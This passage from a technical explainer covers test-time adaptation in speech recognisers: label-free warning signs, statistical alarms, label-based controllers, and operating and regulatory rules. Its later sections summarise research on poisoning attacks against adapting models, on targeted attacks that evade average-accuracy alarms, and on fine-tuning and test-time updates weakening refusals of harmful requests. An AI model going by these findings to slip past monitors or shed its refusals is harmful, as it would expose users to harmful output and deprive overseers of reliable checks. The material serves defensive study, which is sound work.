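7. Before opening the locked test set, write down the smallest gain that would justify the extra delay and memory, and the largest loss that is acceptable in any one condition. For example, the developer might require one point overall and allow no more than half a point of harm on ordinary speech.
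8. Run the best unadapted system and the adapted one on the locked set once. Choose adaptation only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above the required gain and no condition exceeds the permitted loss. Otherwise, release the unadapted system.

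## Monitoring and securing a model that adapts in use

Developers test an adapting system on their own recordings before releasing it. In use, each person's audio changes the model's weights, so the transcripts come from a version of the model that nobody has evaluated.

Tests before release remain very informative with episodic adaptation, because every recording or batch starts from the source model and the developer can test the whole procedure on thousands of clips. With continual adaptation, the weights depend on all earlier recordings and their order. Twenty recordings can arrive in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A bad update may also affect everything that follows.

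### Warning signs that need no transcript

Without correct transcripts, a live system has to rely on indirect signs of trouble:

| Sign | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| High entropy | Sound that leaves the model undecided | Confident mistakes |
| Internal vectors far from their averages on source speech | Unfamiliar acoustic conditions | Wrong words in familiar sound |
| Disagreement with the frozen source model | A transcript that adaptation has largely rewritten | Mistakes that both models make |
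| Too few or too many words | Empty output or long inventions | Wrong words in the right number |
| Repetition | Decoder loops | Fluent invented sentences |

Entropy is a poor warning signal when adaptation also minimizes it. In the earlier three-class example, doubling the scores cut a frame's entropy from 0.44 to 0.09 nats without changing the chosen letter. An alarm set to trigger above 0.3 nats would have stopped, although the transcript was no better. The source model's entropy is still useful because adaptation doesn't change that model's weights. SUTA already runs the source model on every recording, so logging its entropy takes almost no extra computation. This entropy indicates how hard the recording is, but not whether adaptation helped.

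The distance between internal vectors has a similar weakness. Atwany and colleagues found that it tracked invented text closely across datasets when the weights were fixed. But E-BATS includes this distance in its loss, so a small value after adaptation may only mean that the search minimized it.

Disagreement with the source model is hard to interpret because useful adaptation also causes it. With air-conditioner noise at 0 dB, SUTA lowered WER from 65.0% to 41.2%, so the adapted and source models' transcripts differed by at least 23.8 words per 100 spoken. On clean audiobooks, where the WERs were 8.6% and 7.3%, they differed by at most 15.9. A large disagreement is therefore most worrying on recordings that the source model normally handles well.

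Length and repetition take little computation to check. English speakers usually say two or three words per second, so a transcript of a ten-second message that contains no words, or 200, is worth reviewing. The right limit for repetition depends on the model. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* used 1,440 clips in which a sound unit repeats a known number of times, and divided the number of repeats in each transcript by the true number. The 95th percentile of this ratio was 1.00 for Whisper large-v3 and 18.3 for the turbo version. It was 55.0 and 73.3 for two versions fine-tuned on Malay, although both wrote text for fewer clips without speech than OpenAI's own models did. Changing a model's weights can evidently reduce one kind of failure and worsen another. A repetition alarm would also help little with wav2vec 2.0, which Ginjala and colleagues found hardly ever loops.

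Whisper has built-in checks of this kind, based on the average log-probability of its tokens, how far the text can be compressed (repetitive text compresses well) and the estimated probability that the clip contains no speech. If the output seems unreliable, Whisper decodes the clip again with more randomness. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) trained a classifier to detect hallucinations from these three values, but its F1 score was only 23.6%. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* gives one reason, which is that Whisper often assigns high confidence to invented text and a low probability to there being no speech, so the text passes both checks. Production software may also leave out Whisper's decoding loop, which removes most of these controls.

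A separate model can provide a more independent check. *Read What You Hear* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a speech-synthesis model to calculate how likely the recorded sound would be if the transcript were correct. Using this score to refine transcripts cut errors by up to 20%, with the largest gains in noise. The score is attractive as an alarm because adapting the recogniser does not change the synthesis model, though running this second model takes extra memory and time. *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics* (2025), which studies more than 40 recognisers, instead trains a regression model to predict WER without a transcript. Such a predictor would need checking on adapted models, because their mistakes may differ from those of unadapted ones.

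### A statistical alarm for falling accuracy

None of these signs comes with a known rate of false alarms. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed an alarm that does. It sounds when

lower bound on average error since launch > upper bound on source error + tolerance

The source error comes from labelled data like the training data. The lower bound stays valid however often the system checks it, so checking after every batch doesn't add false alarms. With the researchers' settings, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 20% if the average error stays within the limit.

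The difficult part is bounding the error without labels. The method calls a prediction uncertain if 1 minus its highest probability exceeds a threshold. For classification error, the bound is essentially

error ≥ share of new predictions that are uncertain − share of source predictions that are uncertain but correct

If 40% of new predictions are uncertain, and 10% of source predictions were uncertain but correct, the estimated error rate is at least 30%, before allowing for chance variation.

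The bound holds only if uncertain but correct predictions don't become much more common in the new conditions. Confident mistakes can mathematically offset such an increase, so they don't invalidate the bound, but they do make it too low because the method doesn't count them. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the alarm will catch a model that is confidently wrong.

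Adaptation also shrinks the uncertainty that the alarm depends on. Schirmer and colleagues therefore run each adapted model on 1,000 labelled source examples and choose a new threshold that best separates its right and wrong answers.

All their experiments used images. The alarm stayed silent on ordinary photographs and on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the limit. Under severe noise, it sounded in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It also detected a model that the researchers had deliberately collapsed with very large updates. The new thresholds probably helped, since a collapsed model also fails on the labelled source examples. A recogniser that still handled clean speech well but made confident mistakes in a noisy kitchen would be harder to detect.

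The best measure of uncertainty depends on the adaptation method. For T3A and another method that changes only the last layer, the alarm failed under severe shifts when it used the highest probability. It worked better with the distance to the nearest class prototype.

Applying the method to speech would take more work. It needs an error measure with an upper limit, which WER lacks, though a developer could track the share of utterances with a WER above 30%. It also assumes independent data, but consecutive recordings often share a speaker and a room. Re-running 1,000 six-second clips means processing 100 minutes of audio after every change to the model, which rules out using the method with SUTA on a phone. If each of 1,000 phones had its own alarm, up to 200 could raise false alarms.

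An error rate averaged since launch also reacts slowly to a late failure. Suppose the error is 10% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 40%. If the source error is 10% and the tolerance is 5 points, the average takes another 200 batches to reach the 15% limit, even without the margin for chance.

### Using a few labels to decide

A system that can obtain occasional labels can compare the adapted model with the source model directly. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PORTAL, a controller that chooses between them for each batch. Several versions of an image classifier, including the unchanged one, classify every image. PORTAL then requests the correct labels for a few images on which the versions disagree and uses each label to score all the versions.

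It stops when the remaining labels could not change the choice, or when they could not improve it enough to justify their cost. For a single rival, the expected gain in accuracy from any further labelling is at most

(√(d² + s²) − d) / 2

where d is the leader's estimated advantage and s is the uncertainty in that estimate. If d is 3 percentage points and s is 4, further labels can add at most (5 − 3) / 2 = 1 point on average.

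The guarantee assumes that labelled images represent unlabelled ones with the same pattern of predictions. If PORTAL reuses old labels, it also assumes that their relationship to the predictions hasn't changed. When the researchers reversed that relationship partway through a simulated stream, a version that gave all its old labels full weight collected no new ones, and its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 22.5%. Giving old labels less weight raised it to 67.7%.

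PORTAL helped mainly by avoiding harm. On images that arrived grouped by class, one adapted classifier was 22.6% accurate, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged model and 51.3% for PORTAL. On a different stream, always adapting lost 5.8 points, while adapting only when three labels per batch indicated that it would help gained 2.3. In a third test, selection cut the loss from 11.3 points to 0.35, so leaving the model unchanged would still have been slightly better. Choosing between similar outputs takes many labels. Even with 75, the chance of picking the worse of two was 24% to 39%.

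In the same study, keeping an update instead of undoing it raised accuracy by 0.23 points on the current batch but lowered it by 0.20 on the next. A continual system should therefore decide separately whether to use an adapted transcript and whether to keep the weights that produced it.

In a dictation app, users' corrections could serve as labels, but people correct only the mistakes they notice, so the labels would be biased. PORTAL's analysis shows that if the labelled examples are biased enough, adding more of them increases the controller's confidence in the wrong choice. Asking users to check a random sample would be safer.

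### Malicious inputs

Anyone who can send audio to an adapting model can influence its weights. With continual adaptation, a hostile recording could affect the model's output for later recordings. With episodic adaptation on batches, it could affect the output for other people's recordings in the same batch, even if the model resets afterwards.

The measurements come from images. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested batches of 200 images, 20 of them controlled by an attacker. When the model adapted with Tent, the attacker could make it give someone else's image a chosen wrong label 91.5% of the time. Filters offered limited protection because the malicious images tended to have low entropy and small gradients, which methods such as SAR treat as signs of reliable data.

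Their defence replaces the mean in batch normalisation with the median. If five values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, changing the 5 to 500 moves the mean from 3 to 102 but leaves the median at 3. With this change, the attack on Tent succeeded only 0.4% of the time. Without an attack, the defence slightly raised the error on the same dataset, from 66.6% to 69.6% with recomputed batch statistics alone. wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper mainly use other kinds of normalisation, so this defence can't be applied to them directly. It might suit sound classifiers that use batch normalisation, but the experiments didn't include any.

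Park and colleagues mainly assumed an attacker who knows the model, the adaptation method and even the correct labels. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, gave the attacker more realistic access and found adapting models more robust than earlier work had suggested. The damage from an attack may also fade. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023), four methods degraded badly but later recovered, though the paper warns that the bad period could be long enough to cause a safety incident. Newer attacks are harder to notice. The one in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) affects only selected inputs while other predictions look normal, so an alarm based on average accuracy would probably miss it.

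No published experiment appears to have measured whether hostile sound can do lasting damage to a speech recogniser that adapts in use, but there is evidence on related problems. *VenoMave* (2020) showed that an attacker could corrupt a recogniser through its training data. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) showed the same for systems that identify speakers, and notes that the effect of introducing malicious data gradually remains unexplored. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) found that sound from a nearby laptop could disrupt another person's transcription, but that model's weights were fixed, and simple processing of the input countered the recorded attacks.

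### Could adaptation change what a model refuses?

A loss based on confidence doesn't measure whether an answer is appropriate. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to refusing a harmful request and 40% to complying. Lowering the entropy would usually favour refusal. If noise had first shifted the probabilities to 40% for refusing and 60% for complying, the same loss would favour compliance. This is an inference from the loss, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in spoken language models. Wu and colleagues did not test refusals and left open-ended conversation to future work.

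The closest audio evidence comes from fine-tuning, which uses labelled examples and keeps the changes. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) trained three models on harmless spoken questions and then gave them harmful requests. In one test set, Qwen2.5-Omni complied with 0.2% of the requests before training and 5% to 12% after training on random selections of the harmless data. Kimi-Audio complied with 4.6% before training, 2.9% to 32.7% after training on random selections, and 87.1% after training on the least favourable selection.

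The audio encoders stayed frozen, so the change came from the language model. In the two models whose internal activity the researchers examined, a signal associated with refusal weakened in the later layers, and they conclude that the models still recognised harmful content but stopped refusing it. Adding a written instruction to refuse harmful requests brought compliance with those requests close to zero on that test set. All the harmful requests used one synthetic voice, so the exact rates may differ for real speakers.

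Wu and colleagues' method makes much smaller, temporary changes, but some are to normalisation layers in the language model, the part where refusals weakened in these experiments.

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) updated text models without labels by rewarding them for agreeing with their own majority answer. AQA-TTRL applies the same approach to audio questions. Adapting on mathematics problems barely changed how often five models complied with harmful requests, with 14 of the 15 results moving by six points or less. When the researchers added 50 ordinary instruction-following prompts, compliance with harmful requests rose in all three models tested. They suggest that the updates rewarded following instructions in general.

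In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) updated text models to predict the wording of each request before the models answered it. The average share of harmful requests that a model answered at least once in ten tries rose from 4% to 17%, although the larger models changed little. The results show that a few temporary updates can weaken refusals without any harmful training examples. The figures don't transfer to Wu and colleagues' method, which uses a different training loss, entropy minimisation.

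Antonelli and colleagues also propose a check that compares the model before and after an update on a private set of harmful requests. If the updated model assigns much higher probability to harmful answers, the provider rejects the update. In tests against deliberate misuse, the check caught every attack and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless updates, though an attacker who knew about it might evade it. An audio version should use spoken requests in clean and noisy conditions, and include harmless requests to detect excessive refusals. It should count garbled answers separately, because in one test an automated judge wrongly labelled all 50 garbled outputs harmful.

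### Operating rules

**Limits and fallback.** Besides keeping the source model, the system should cap the number of updates and how far the weights can move. If the adapted transcript is empty, repetitive or far too long, the system can discard the update and return the source transcript. If the source transcript has the same fault, the system should ask the user to repeat the message.

A system that adapts continually should periodically test its current weights on a small, fixed set of labelled recordings, including clean speech. Fifty clips of six seconds each add up to five minutes of audio, which a phone could process while charging. These tests would reveal collapse and forgetting, but not mistakes confined to the user's own surroundings. If the model fails a test, the system should reset it.

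A service that keeps separate weights for each user should also avoid adapting on batches that mix users. For wav2vec 2.0 Base, the weights that CEA changes take about 18 MB per user at four bytes per weight. A correction vector like E-BATS's takes 2 KB, plus about 1 MB if the system also stores the search state. Systems that combine changes from many devices need additional protection. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) examines how a malicious participant could exploit personalisation in such a system.

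**Logs.** To investigate a bad transcript, a developer needs to know which model produced it. For episodic adaptation, the developer can reproduce the weights from the source model version, settings, random seed and recording. For continual adaptation, the developer also needs a snapshot of the weights or the full history of updates. Routine logs can omit the audio and transcript, and record the number of updates, any warning signs, and the time and reason for each reset.

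Adapted weights may retain personal information even after the audio is deleted, because they reflect the speaker's voice and surroundings. It is uncertain how much an outsider could recover from them, so the cautious choice is to encrypt them, keep them on the device where possible, and delete them when the user's account is deleted. Saved snapshots of the weights need the same protection and an expiry date.

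### Rules for systems that change after release

The EU's AI Act has provisions for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Under Article 43, a change doesn't require a new conformity assessment if the provider planned it and documented it in the original assessment. A model that adapts continually seems to count as one that "continues to learn", but it is less clear whether a model that resets after every recording does.

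The Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, but not ordinary dictation. It bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

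In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers seek advance authorisation for changes to a device through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, first finalised in December 2024, asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. It covers automatic changes and changes that differ from one device to another, so it could in principle apply to a hearing aid that adapts to its wearer's surroundings. The maker would have to specify how far the model may change and show that it remains safe and effective within those limits. This is much easier for a small correction that is regularly reset than for weights that can drift indefinitely.
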